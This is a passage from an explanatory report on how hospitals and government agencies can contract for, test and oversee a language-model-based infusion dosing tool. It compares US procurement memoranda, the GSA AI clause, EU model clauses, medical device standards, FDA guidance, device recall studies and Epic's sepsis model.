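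The test data "should not be accessible to the vendor". This is a recommendation, so an agency can comply with the memorandum and still hand over its test cases. M-25-21 lists giving evaluation data to the vendor as one way to test a model that the agency can't inspect. If the hospital can query the tool itself, it should avoid that method to keep its test cases hidden.

Even with a good right to test, a buyer will find errors slowly. The infusion tool makes 12,500 recommendations between quarterly tests, about 12 of them dangerous. If an update tripled the rate of dangerous errors from 0.1% to 0.3%, the hospital could run 500 independent test cases and still have a 22% chance of finding none. Quarterly tests can help the hospital decide whether to keep the tool, but they can't protect patients treated between tests.

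The terms on repairs are much weaker. OMB only encourages agencies to require that vendors monitor performance and correct behavior that the contract defines as unacceptable. It also encourages them to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor return to the previous version if the new one fails. Where relevant, agencies should "consider" asking for notice before the vendor adds new AI features.

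An agency can therefore follow every "must" in the memorandum, discover a dangerous error with its own tests, and have no specific right to make the vendor fix it. General contract law may help, and the agency can stop using the product or decline to renew. But a hospital that depends on the tool needs a repair, so it should treat the encouraged terms as mandatory. It also has to define "unacceptable" in writing. For the infusion tool, that could mean any rate outside the range that two pharmacists independently consider safe.

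The memorandum requires terms against vendor lock-in, such as help transferring knowledge and data to a new supplier. These terms matter for safety too, since a buyer that would struggle to switch suppliers has little power to insist on a correction.

Agencies could save effort by sharing what they learn, such as a definition of "unacceptable" that one VA hospital has tested. The memorandum told GSA to build an online repository of contract language and other resources for the executive branch. But a year later, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from GAO, Congress's audit office, still urged agencies to collect and apply lessons from their purchases.

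### The GSA clause

GSA's clause 552.239-7001 goes further than the memoranda because it puts duties directly on the vendor. It took effect on October 19, 2026, as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own regulations for a whole category of contracts. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers, the officials who sign and manage federal contracts, can also add it to existing contracts.

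*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and the model receives or produces government data. The infusion tool would qualify if the VA bought it through GSA, because the model reads patients' records and writes recommendations. The clause would not cover a dose calculator that used a different kind of trained model, even if it made the same mistakes. The scope is drawn this way because the clause's main purpose is to protect data.

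This purpose also limits the two notice deadlines. The vendor must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause, but a dangerous error is not necessarily a violation. The clause calls for "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to put accuracy first, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. If the vendor made those efforts and the tool still recommended 4 instead of 1, the vendor could argue that it had no violation to report.

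The other deadline, seven calendar days, applies to a change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails, increases bias, or degrades its performance or truthfulness. The infusion tool makes about 960 recommendations in seven days, so the notice could easily arrive after a patient has received a wrong dose. The rule also covers only changes, so it doesn't apply if the model has always made poor recommendations for patients with failing kidneys.

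To close both gaps, the hospital's contract should require the vendor to report any dangerous error it learns of, even if the vendor broke no promise and the model did not change.

The government's right to suspend use of the model "at any time" is the clause's best term for containing a failure, because the agency doesn't have to prove a fault first. To use that right at night, a hospital still needs its own off switch and fallback. It should also settle in advance whether it has to pay while the tool is off, because paying for an idle tool may pressure staff to turn it back on too soon.

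If the government terminates the contract for cause, the vendor owes decommissioning costs (the cost of removing the product) up to 25% of the value of the affected order. This payment does not compensate injured patients. On a $400,000 order, the cap would be $100,000, so if removing the tool and retraining staff cost $250,000, the hospital would have to cover the other $150,000 from other funds.

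Two other terms in the clause also help a hospital. The first overrides conflicting terms of service, including those that a user accepts with a click, so a vendor can't use them to cancel its duties. The second requires the vendor to pass its duties down to subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data. The definition of a subcontractor includes any supplier that processes such data in connection with the contract. If the tool sends patients' records to the model supplier's servers, the supplier should fall within that definition. The vendor would then have to pass its duties down to the supplier, even though the supplier had previously promised the hospital nothing.

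If the vendor downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and runs it on its own servers, the model's developer never handles the data and has no obligations to the hospital. The vendor is still responsible for meeting the clause, so the hospital should ask whether the vendor has the staff to correct a model it didn't build.

### What changed between the drafts

GSA published a first draft in March 2026, a second in June and the final text at the end of September. The first, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all contracts for AI capabilities, banned foreign AI systems, and claimed a license to use the AI for any lawful government purpose. It also contained several terms on failures that a hospital could copy today, whatever GSA kept of them:

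- The vendor had to report a confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours, give daily updates until it was resolved, and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days.
- The product had to record which model handled a request and why, and which sources it retrieved.
- The government could run its own automated tests on the live product at any time, and the vendor could not train on the test data.
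- The vendor had to make a reasonable effort to offer a new model alongside the old one for 30 days before a major change, or 15 days before a minor one.

The overlap would have suited the infusion tool well because 30 days are enough for a silent trial of the new model on 3,000 recommendations. Fifteen days would yield only about 2,050.

The March draft said that the AI must not refuse to produce outputs because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", which could have made the tool more dangerous. GSA was presumably thinking of vendors that restrict government uses they dislike. But a rule that withholds a dose when the kidney result is too old is also a vendor's policy, so an agency could have objected to it. A buyer who copies the draft should leave that term out and say expressly that the product may withhold an answer for safety reasons.

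GSA opened comments on the second draft of its AI contract clause on June 17 with *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). According to the law firm Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new draft covers only language models that process government data and replaces the first draft's ban on foreign AI with a preference for American models. It no longer requires vendors to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. It also caps decommissioning costs, which vendors would owe only if they failed to fix a problem after written notice. PubKGroup, which covers government contracting, lists 72-hour incident notification among the draft's requirements.

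The June draft divided the AI supply chain into four roles, from the company that trains the model to the one that delivers the finished product, and gave each its own duties. In its comments, the Professional Services Council, an association of government contractors, called the duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable and asked for a phased timetable (PSC, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had major objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026). Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause largely adopts that principle.

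This approach makes sense for protecting data but is less convincing for handling errors, because a fault in the model can injure a patient even if its developer never sees the patient's record.

The final text also broadened the government's right to suspend use by allowing it "at any time". Both drafts had allowed suspension until the vendor had satisfactorily addressed performance issues, which had left room to argue about whether there was an issue at all.

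Most of the public debate was about politics and data. The drafts had required models to follow "unbiased AI principles", a phrase from a 2025 executive order, and the final clause drops most of that language. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) takes its title from the reaction to the change by Jessica Tillipman, who runs the government procurement law program at George Washington University. She called the earlier requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the final version was much better but worried that officials could still interpret "objectivity" to suit a political agenda. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation raised a similar concern about the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content".

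These concerns are fair, but none of them is about a wrong output that injures someone. A VA hospital should treat the clause as a minimum for data protection and add its own terms on dangerous errors.

### The EU's model clauses

The European Commission's model clauses for buying high-risk AI, *MCC-AI-High-Risk* (2025), cover more of failure handling than any of the American texts. They are a working document that doesn't represent the Commission's official position, and public bodies can choose whether to attach them to their main contracts. Once the parties sign, nearly all the duties are binding on the vendor.

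Before delivery, the supplier must set up a risk management system, which it must maintain for the whole contract. The supplier must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them. It must then test whether the measures work, using metrics and thresholds it fixed in advance. If the buyer asks, the supplier must also test the AI in the buyer's own environment, which for the infusion tool could mean the hospital's laboratory connection and record system.

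The supplier decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A hospital may judge that risk differently because its patients bear it, so the hospital should reserve the decision for itself or at least require its own written approval.

The AI must automatically log events that help identify a risk to health or safety. The supplier keeps control of the logs and hands them over when the contract ends. The buyer can choose to have real-time access to them. A hospital should always choose it, because without it, a hospital investigating last night's morphine error would have to rely on its general right to information that shows compliance.

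The EU clauses next require human oversight. Staff must be able to understand the AI's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Of these texts, only the EU clauses mention a safe state, and they don't define it. A supplier could comply with a system that just shows a blank screen when stopped, so the hospital has to define its own safe state for each drug in the contract, with a time limit.

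The clauses leave the hardest parts to the buyer. Annex G contains only an instruction to describe the required levels of accuracy. Annex H, on robustness, safety and cybersecurity, states some general aims, such as making the system "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but the buyer has to supply the measures for achieving them.

A careless entry in Annex G can undermine the rest of the contract. If the hospital writes "99% accuracy", the infusion tool meets the requirement even though it makes 50 dangerous errors a year. The hospital should instead set a maximum number of dangerous errors, and a separate maximum for those affecting patients with failing kidneys.

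The hospital also has to check that it can measure whether the tool meets the limit it chooses. Showing with 95% confidence that the tool meets a limit of 0.02%, or ten dangerous errors a year, would take about 15,000 cases without a dangerous error, which is more than three and a half months of the tool's output. The hospital could therefore set a looser limit for acceptance and a stricter one for the first year of use.

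For Annex H, the hospital could turn the claims in the tool's safety case into requirements, and add that the tool must clear old recommendations from the screen when it loses its connection.

The duty to correct problems depends on these entries. If the supplier has reason to think that the AI doesn't conform to the clauses, it must take corrective action "immediately" and inform the buyer. The clauses set no fixed deadline for the notice, so a supplier could spend two weeks on a repair before telling the hospital. If the tool meets the accuracy level in Annex G, the supplier might not accept that it fails to conform.

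The right to audit is stronger. The buyer can audit the supplier once a year and whenever a substantial modification occurs. It can use an independent auditor, interview staff and visit the supplier's premises. The audit report sets a reasonable deadline for the supplier to fix any defects, and a supplier that misses the deadline is automatically in default. The buyer can publish the conclusions. It normally pays for the audit and pays the supplier a reasonable fee, but it owes the supplier no fee if the audit finds a breach. A small hospital may struggle to afford even one audit a year, but could share the cost with other customers.

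The supplier's indemnity covers claims over intellectual property, data protection and "equivalent rights", but it doesn't mention injury. If a patient sues over a morphine overdose, the hospital has to seek compensation from the supplier under the main contract or the general law.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, has a more basic objection to regulating AI through purchasing. In his book *Digital Technologies and Public Procurement* (2024), he argues that public buyers lack the skills and independence to act as gatekeepers, and that an independent authority should do this instead. The blank annexes illustrate his point, because a hospital that doesn't know what to write in Annex G will probably ask the supplier, which then sets its own standard. An authority could publish minimum levels for common uses, but it couldn't know how long a particular ward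 takes to reach a pharmacist, so the hospital would still need to write some of the contract itself.

European buyers can't yet rely on the AI Act, the EU law whose duties the clauses mirror. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as AI that helps decide who receives public benefits. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including many medical devices, they were postponed to August 2, 2028. A public hospital that buys the infusion tool before then has to impose these AI-specific duties through its contract.

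Britain and Australia mainly add ways to address AI that a buyer may not know a supplier is using. The British government's procurement policy note on AI, PPN 017, offers questions buyers can use to have bidders disclose their use of AI. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses that also cover AI a supplier uses internally while delivering a service, which the GSA clause generally leaves out. A hospital might need this protection if, for example, an outside pharmacy firm used a chatbot to calculate doses and sent only the results.

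### What governments put in their contracts

Model contract clauses protect a buyer only if the contract includes them, and American state contracts seldom seem to. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) sorted the provisions of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah by subject and found that 77% were boilerplate. Transparency accounted for 5.3%, cybersecurity for 3.0%, and fairness and accountability for 2.4%.

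These figures are for provisions, not contracts. Five good accountability provisions in a contract of 200 would be only 2.5% of the total. A buyer therefore can't use the analysis to work out how many contracts lack a duty to report or correct errors, and failure handling is not one of its published categories. The sample size is also given as "thousands" of contracts in one place and "over 1000" in another. Still, boilerplate written for ordinary software is unlikely to cover what happens when a model gives different answers to the same question.

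Weak terms can last a long time because some of the contracts run for a decade or more. They also spread through cooperative purchasing, which states often use. One state negotiates a contract, and others adopt it without running their own competition. If the first state forgets to ask for the logs, every later buyer's contract will lack that requirement too. A good clause could spread just as easily, so a hospital that joins a shared contract should find out whether it can add its own terms.

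The federation recommends standard clauses based on NIST's framework, closer review of riskier purchases, and a fact sheet from every AI vendor. Of these, standard clauses would help most with failure handling, provided they include the steps missing from the existing texts. The table compares those texts. Any entry that cites a draft of the GSA clause describes only that draft.

| Step | M-25-21 | M-25-22 | GSA clause | EU model clauses |
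|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Agency must test before use and monitor afterwards | Contract must allow regular testing and monitoring | Government may run its own automated tests | Supplier must test before delivery; staff must be able to spot anomalies |
| Containment | Fail-safe where practicable | No specific term | Government may suspend use at any time | Stop function that leads to a safe state |
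| Fallback | No specific term | No specific term | No specific term in the March draft | No specific term |
| Recording | Traceability where possible | Encourages documentation for tracking performance | March draft: keep logs for 90 days after a security incident | Automatic logs; real-time access optional |
| Reporting | Agency reports waivers to OMB, not errors | Agency should consider requiring notice of new features | 72 hours for material violations, seven days for harmful changes | Supplier must report non-conformity, with no fixed deadline |
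| Correction | Agency must mitigate problems and stop non-compliant uses | Encourages terms on repair and rollback | June draft: chance to fix problems before termination for cause | Immediate corrective action; set deadline after an audit |
| Compensation | Human review and appeal, but no payment | No specific term | Decommissioning costs up to 25% of the order | Indemnity for intellectual property and data claims, not injury |

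## What medical device software rules require, and what clearance leaves out

Procurement rules leave a hospital to decide how a tool might injure someone and which safeguards it needs, but medical device law gives that work to the manufacturer, whoever the buyer is. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a think tank, AI is a medical device in the United States if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. If the infusion tool is a device, the vendor is normally its manufacturer and must keep records of how the tool could fail, which the hospital can ask to see.

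### How ISO 14971 works

ISO 14971, last revised in 2019, is the international standard for managing medical device risks. US law doesn't require manufacturers to follow it, but most do, because the FDA recognizes the standard and the agency's quality rules require them to manage risk.

The manufacturer starts with a plan that sets criteria for which risks it will accept. The standard requires these criteria but doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. The manufacturer then describes the intended use and any misuse it can reasonably foresee, such as a nurse setting a child's infusion with a tool meant for adult patients.

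Next it traces how a hazard could reach a patient. For the morphine patient, the hazard is too much of the drug. The sequence of events starts when the patient's kidneys fail. The tool fails to account for the new blood result and recommends 4 millilitres an hour, the nurse confirms it, and the pump delivers it. The patient is then exposed to the hazard, which the standard calls a hazardous situation. If nobody steps in, the harm is that the patient stops breathing.

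Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability. The standard's annex splits the probability into P1, the chance that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2, the chance that it then leads to harm. Suppose nurses confirm 20 of the tool's 50 dangerous errors a year. P1 is then 20 in 50,000 recommendations, or 0.04%. If one in ten of those patients suffers serious harm before anyone notices, P2 is 10%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.004% chance of serious harm per recommendation, or two seriously harmed patients a year.

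If the plan doesn't allow that, the manufacturer has to add a risk control, verify that it works and estimate the risk again. Suppose a fixed dose limit stops 15 of the 20 wrong rates. The residual risk is that the other five would seriously harm one patient every two years. The manufacturer also has to look for new risks that the control creates. For example, a limit that blocks a necessary increase could leave a patient in pain. The manufacturer then judges whether the benefits outweigh the overall residual risk, and after launch it reopens the analysis if experience contradicts its estimates.

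The way a manufacturer expresses the residual risk can make it seem small. Serious harm to one patient every two years at this hospital is one case in 100,000 recommendations, which a risk table might well label "remote". But if 100 hospitals used the tool as much, it would seriously harm 50 patients a year. The hospital should ask whether each probability is per recommendation, per patient or per year, and where the numbers came from.

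### Why warnings come last

ISO 14971 also ranks the controls. The manufacturer must first try to make the design itself safer, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and training.

For the infusion tool, a safer design might use the language model only to find the patient's weight and blood results, and a fixed formula to calculate the rate. The formula can't invent a rate, but the model could still give it last month's kidney result. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, describes a similar design in UpDoc's product, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. A language model handles the conversation, and a fixed protocol constrains what the product does.

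A protective measure might be a dose limit, or a rule that withholds the rate when the blood result is too old. A warning might be an on-screen reminder for the nurse to check the patient's kidneys. Warnings come last because they work only if a busy person reads them and acts on them. If the vendor's risk file lists "the nurse will verify the rate" as the control for hazard after hazard, the hospital should ask why the vendor couldn't use a stronger one.

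AAMI TIR34971, a 2023 companion guide for machine learning, adds guidance on hazards that are less common in ordinary software, including biased data and users who trust the output too much. Such overtrust directly undermines the nurse's check.

### Software safety classes

A second standard, IEC 62304, covers how manufacturers develop and maintain device software. The manufacturer assigns the software to one of three safety classes by assuming that it will fail and asking how badly someone could be hurt. A vendor therefore can't get a lower class by arguing that its model rarely makes mistakes.

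| Class | Worst result of a software failure, after counting controls outside the software | Development work |
|---|---|---|
| A | No unacceptable risk | Written requirements, system testing, maintenance and handling of problems |
| B | Unacceptable risk of a non-serious injury | Also a documented architecture, and testing of the parts and how they fit together |
| C | Unacceptable risk of death or serious injury | Also a detailed design for each unit and stricter checks |

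On its own, the infusion tool belongs in class C, but a risk control outside the software can lower its class. The original 2006 standard counted only hardware controls and let them lower the class by one step. A 2015 amendment also counts independent software and healthcare procedures, and a strong enough control can now lower the class from C to A.

This is reasonable when the control stops the error in question. Suppose the pump refuses any morphine rate above 3 millilitres an hour. That would stop a recommendation of 40, or the 4 that the tool recommended for the morphine patient. But the pump would have accepted a recommendation of 3, even though the patient needed 1 and was already receiving 2. The limit therefore can't justify a lower class for errors involving failing kidneys.

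The class can also depend on things the hospital controls. A vendor might count the nurse's confirmation, or the limits the hospital programs into its pumps, as an external control. If the pumps have no such limits, the vendor's argument for the lower class fails, possibly without anyone noticing. So the hospital should ask what the class is, which external controls it depends on, and who is supposed to provide each one.

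A second edition of IEC 62304 has been in preparation for years. National committees voted down one draft in 2021, and a later draft proposed two levels of rigor in place of the three classes. Developers built most products now in use under the 2006 edition or its 2015 amendment. "Compliant with IEC 62304" is ambiguous, so the contract should name the edition.

The standard calls a component that the manufacturer didn't develop under these rules "software of unknown provenance", which would normally include the model supplier's language model. In classes B and C, the manufacturer has to specify what it needs the component to do and review any list of known bugs that the supplier publishes. Reviewing a bug list works well for a database, whose bugs have numbers and fixes, but no model supplier can list all the questions its model will get wrong.

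### The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a January 2025 draft of what manufacturers should send the agency when they apply to market an AI device. It was still a draft when Taylor (2026) reported, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that finalizing it was one of the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year beginning in October 2026. Even a final version would not be binding, because "should" in FDA guidance means that something is recommended, not required.

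The FDA wants a risk management file that covers the device's whole life and includes the risk that users misunderstand the information the device gives them. It recommends testing performance on data separate from the training data, reporting results by subgroup with confidence intervals, and studying how people perform with the device where that matters. A manufacturer that relies on monitoring to control a risk should describe how it will detect changes in performance, respond to them and inform users.

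A vendor that has recently applied for clearance should have much of this ready. The hospital needs to check which subgroups the vendor chose. Results by age, sex and race could all look good even if the software performs badly for patients with failing kidneys, because those patients are spread across every group.

### The August 2026 paper on generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is a request for comments and sets no new policy, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

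The paper ranks risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relies on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. A score for the risk of future heart disease is at the first level, and a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care is at the second. For potential harm, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision.

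The infusion tool directs an action because it gives a specific rate. If it also entered the rate into the pump for the nurse to approve, it would probably move up to supervised action. Its consequences are severe either way. Innolitics reports that the FDA ranks advice on adjusting long-acting insulin high on this axis even though the advice is "just information", and advice on a morphine rate is very similar.

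A vendor can't move down the scale by changing its wording. According to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend".

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, because less oversight makes harm from a wrong output more likely. The comparison is a fair first approximation, but a buyer still needs to know the error rate and the controls. A supervised tool that makes a dangerous error every week may be riskier than an autonomous one with a hard limit that keeps its doses safe.

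The FDA is considering testing these devices with an approach modeled on how doctors qualify. Testing would start with benchmarks in ten areas. One covers dosing by weight and kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values, where a hospital would most want to find the infusion tool's errors. Another involves repeating the same case, and a third treats false confidence as a safety failure. The manufacturer would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, which could range from past cases to a silent trial to a randomized study. Hospitals can already use the ten areas as a test plan.

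The paper's most consequential idea is one the FDA is still considering, which is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, which has lobbied for this since 2024 and sells related services, argues that a study before launch tests one frozen version on one population, while monitoring also catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is right about the limits of a single study, but the patients treated while the evidence comes in bear the extra uncertainty, and monitoring can be slow. Clinicians who checked a random 1% of the infusion tool's recommendations would have only a 39% chance of seeing even one dangerous recommendation in a year. The sampled reviews in Utah's acne pilot have the same weakness. Lenz also observes that the FDA has been reluctant in practice to make this trade for other devices.

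### What physicians, hospitals and industry told the FDA

The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, from the regulatory affairs society RAPS. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it. The physicians' association AMA has called for risk-based oversight that still supports responsible innovation. The hospital association AHA had already asked in December 2025 for risk-based standards on how vendors measure their devices after deployment. It told the agency that existing frameworks don't yet fully account for bias, hallucinations and drift.

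The providers have a strong case about the model itself, but even if a regulator made developers wholly responsible, the hospital would still have to arrange the fallback.

Business groups mostly worry about unclear categories. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two manufacturers could now rank similar products differently. The Chamber also opposes using the grid as a de facto new classification system, and it wants the ranking to account for any review by a qualified person before the output affects care. That makes sense if the reviewer is a pharmacist with ten minutes per case, but it would be a mistake if the reviewer is a nurse who rarely sees a dangerous error, unless the vendor has measured how many errors nurses catch.

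Stakeholders disagreed about how the FDA should regulate generative AI before the agency released its discussion paper. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported that the device makers' group AdvaMed was satisfied with the FDA's existing powers, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways. The law firm Covington wrote in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA has since put draft guidance on generative AI on its priority list for fiscal 2027, but hospitals that buy before it is issued will have to manage without it.

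### What clearance does not tell a buyer

Most AI devices reach the US market through clearance. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and the FDA reviews the evidence without testing the device itself. According to the FDA's draft guidance, an AI device can be equivalent to one without AI if both have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

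Clearance therefore doesn't show how the tool will perform in a particular hospital, which only a local test can establish. The manufacturer's test patients may have had healthier kidneys than the hospital's own, and its test sites may have received blood results in 20 minutes, while the hospital waits two hours.

The FDA also reviews a device for its intended use. Clearance for adults on general wards is not evidence that the tool works for children or in intensive care, though it may produce a rate that looks reliable for both. A product can also combine a cleared function with others that the FDA has never reviewed. The hospital should read the exact statement of intended use and have the tool set up to give no output for patients outside it.

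Failures of the upstream model are the hardest to cover. Covington explains that the FDA's approach requires the device manufacturer to evaluate the finished device, and the model is not cleared on its own. But Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, points out that manufacturers often know little about another company's model, including its design and training data. If the supplier changes the model after clearance, the evidence may no longer describe the current product.

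The FDA has suggested that model suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, which device makers could cite in their applications. The file could cover known failures in healthcare and commitments to give notice of updates. This could improve the FDA's review, but the FDA acknowledges that suppliers have limited incentive to disclose. Hospitals would never see the file, so they still need vendors to promise notice of model changes.

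A buyer should also find out which part of a product the clearance covers. A government spokesperson told the trade news site MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. Innolitics, however, counts UpDoc's product as a cleared device that contains a language model. The two accounts may differ because of their dates or their definitions, since UpDoc's product relies heavily on fixed rules. That design is much safer than one in which the model picks the dose, so a clearance like UpDoc's is a weak precedent for a tool that works that way.

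### How often manufacturers recall AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. Wrong diagnoses or measurements were the most common cause, followed by lost or delayed function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and most of the recalled devices had not been tested in a clinical trial.

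Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar recall rate in an overlapping sample. Of 691 devices cleared by July 2023, manufacturers had recalled 40 (5.8%) a total of 113 times, mainly for software problems. Almost half of the devices' public summaries didn't state the study design, and more than 95% gave no demographic information about the patients.

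These rates don't measure how often AI injures people. A recall can be a software update or a new warning rather than a withdrawal, and the fault may lie in a part of the device unrelated to AI. A silent failure may never lead to a recall, because someone has to notice it first. The timing of recalls also needs careful interpretation because many of the devices were new, and a device authorized in 2024 could only have had an early recall by the time of the study.

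Still, the hospital should review the software most closely for at least the first year and have the vendor send it every recall notice directly, including notices about earlier versions.

### Decision support that needs no clearance

Some software that advises clinicians isn't legally a device at all. Congress created this exemption in 2016, and the FDA revised its guidance on it in January 2026. Software has to meet four conditions:

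- It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

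The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that developers can struggle to tell whether a software function counts as a medical device. Programs that warn of drug interactions or match a patient to a published guideline are usually exempt. An alarm for a sudden life-threatening condition usually isn't, because staff have no time to review the basis for it. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's updated guidance also considers whether software supports a professional's judgment or replaces and directs it.

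The 2026 revision changed how the FDA treats software that gives a single recommendation, which matters for dosing. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Earlier guidance had favored software that offered a list of options.

The vendor could argue that the infusion tool qualifies because it reads records, advises a nurse and can display the blood result and guideline behind each rate. The argument is weakest on the fourth condition, because a nurse may have neither the time nor the training to recalculate a rate, and a language model's explanation may not reflect how it arrived at the number. The argument would fail if the tool analyzed the signal from an oxygen monitor or set the pump itself.

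Reading the oxygen monitor could help the tool detect an overdose, but it would also make the tool a regulated device, so a vendor might leave the feature out. The Chamber raises the same concern about the FDA's grid, where sharp boundaries could lead manufacturers to base their designs on the categories instead of the risk.

If the tool is exempt, the FDA doesn't review it before sale, and device law doesn't require the vendor to keep a risk file or report injuries. The hospital's own demands are then the main safeguard. It should first have the vendor state in writing whether the FDA has cleared the product and for what use, or which exemption the vendor relies on and why. An exempt vendor can still follow ISO 14971 and IEC 62304, and the contract can require it to.

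### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals have already learned the risks of using models without outside review. Epic, an electronic health records company, offered a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it, although there was little independent evidence of how well it worked.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Epic had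 reported 76% to 83% on this measure.

Epic overhauled its sepsis model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before use, so the 2021 figures shouldn't count against the current version. The FDA made clear in its 2022 guidance that it considered sepsis alarms to be devices, and in 2024 it authorized an AI sepsis test from another company, Prenosis.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) showed that the original model's accuracy fell to about the level of chance without the predictions made after clinicians had recognized the illness. Some of its apparent accuracy came from data that existed only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. The infusion tool's test results could be inflated in the same way if its test cases include notes in which a pharmacist had already worked out the new rate. The hospital should cut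 off each test record at the moment the nurse would have asked for a recommendation.

Since January 2025, federal certification rules have also required developers of health record software to tell customers how they built and tested the predictive tools they supply. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing most of this requirement, so a buyer should put the same requirement in the contract.

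### Four documents to request

Manufacturers don't normally publish their risk files, so the hospital will probably have to sign a confidentiality agreement to see them. It should ask for these four documents before the final price negotiation:

| Document | What it should contain | What to look for in the infusion tool's version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management summary | Hazards, sequences of events, controls, and the software safety class with its reasons | Whether a missed kidney result appears, and whether its only control is the nurse |
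| Known residual risks | What remains after the controls, with the units and evidence for each probability | Risks that depend on something the hospital must provide, such as pump limits |
| Unresolved anomalies | Known defects that the vendor hasn't fixed, and why it considers each acceptable | Unit errors, old rates that stay on the screen, and repeated wrong answers for one type of patient |
| Monitoring plan | What the vendor measures, how often, what triggers action, and who tells the hospital | Separate results for high-risk patients, and a check after every change to the model |

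The list of unresolved anomalies is often the most revealing document. The FDA asks for one in applications for device software, so a vendor with a cleared product should have it. If the list is empty for a product built on a language model, the vendor is probably counting only bugs in its own code. The hospital should ask the vendor to add the wrong answers it found in testing and couldn't eliminate.

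The same request should cover security, since an attacker can also cause a wrong dose. Arnett (2026) reports that the FDA now recognizes AAMI CR515, a consensus report on the cybersecurity of machine-learning devices. Arnett suggests that hospitals ask vendors about it during purchasing.

A vendor may refuse to hand over the full file because it contains trade secrets. The hospital can then propose that its pharmacist and clinical engineer read the file at the vendor's office, and that the vendor attach the residual risks and the monitoring plan to the contract. If the vendor refuses this too, the hospital would have to accept risks it can't see, and for a tool that sets morphine rates it should look for another vendor.

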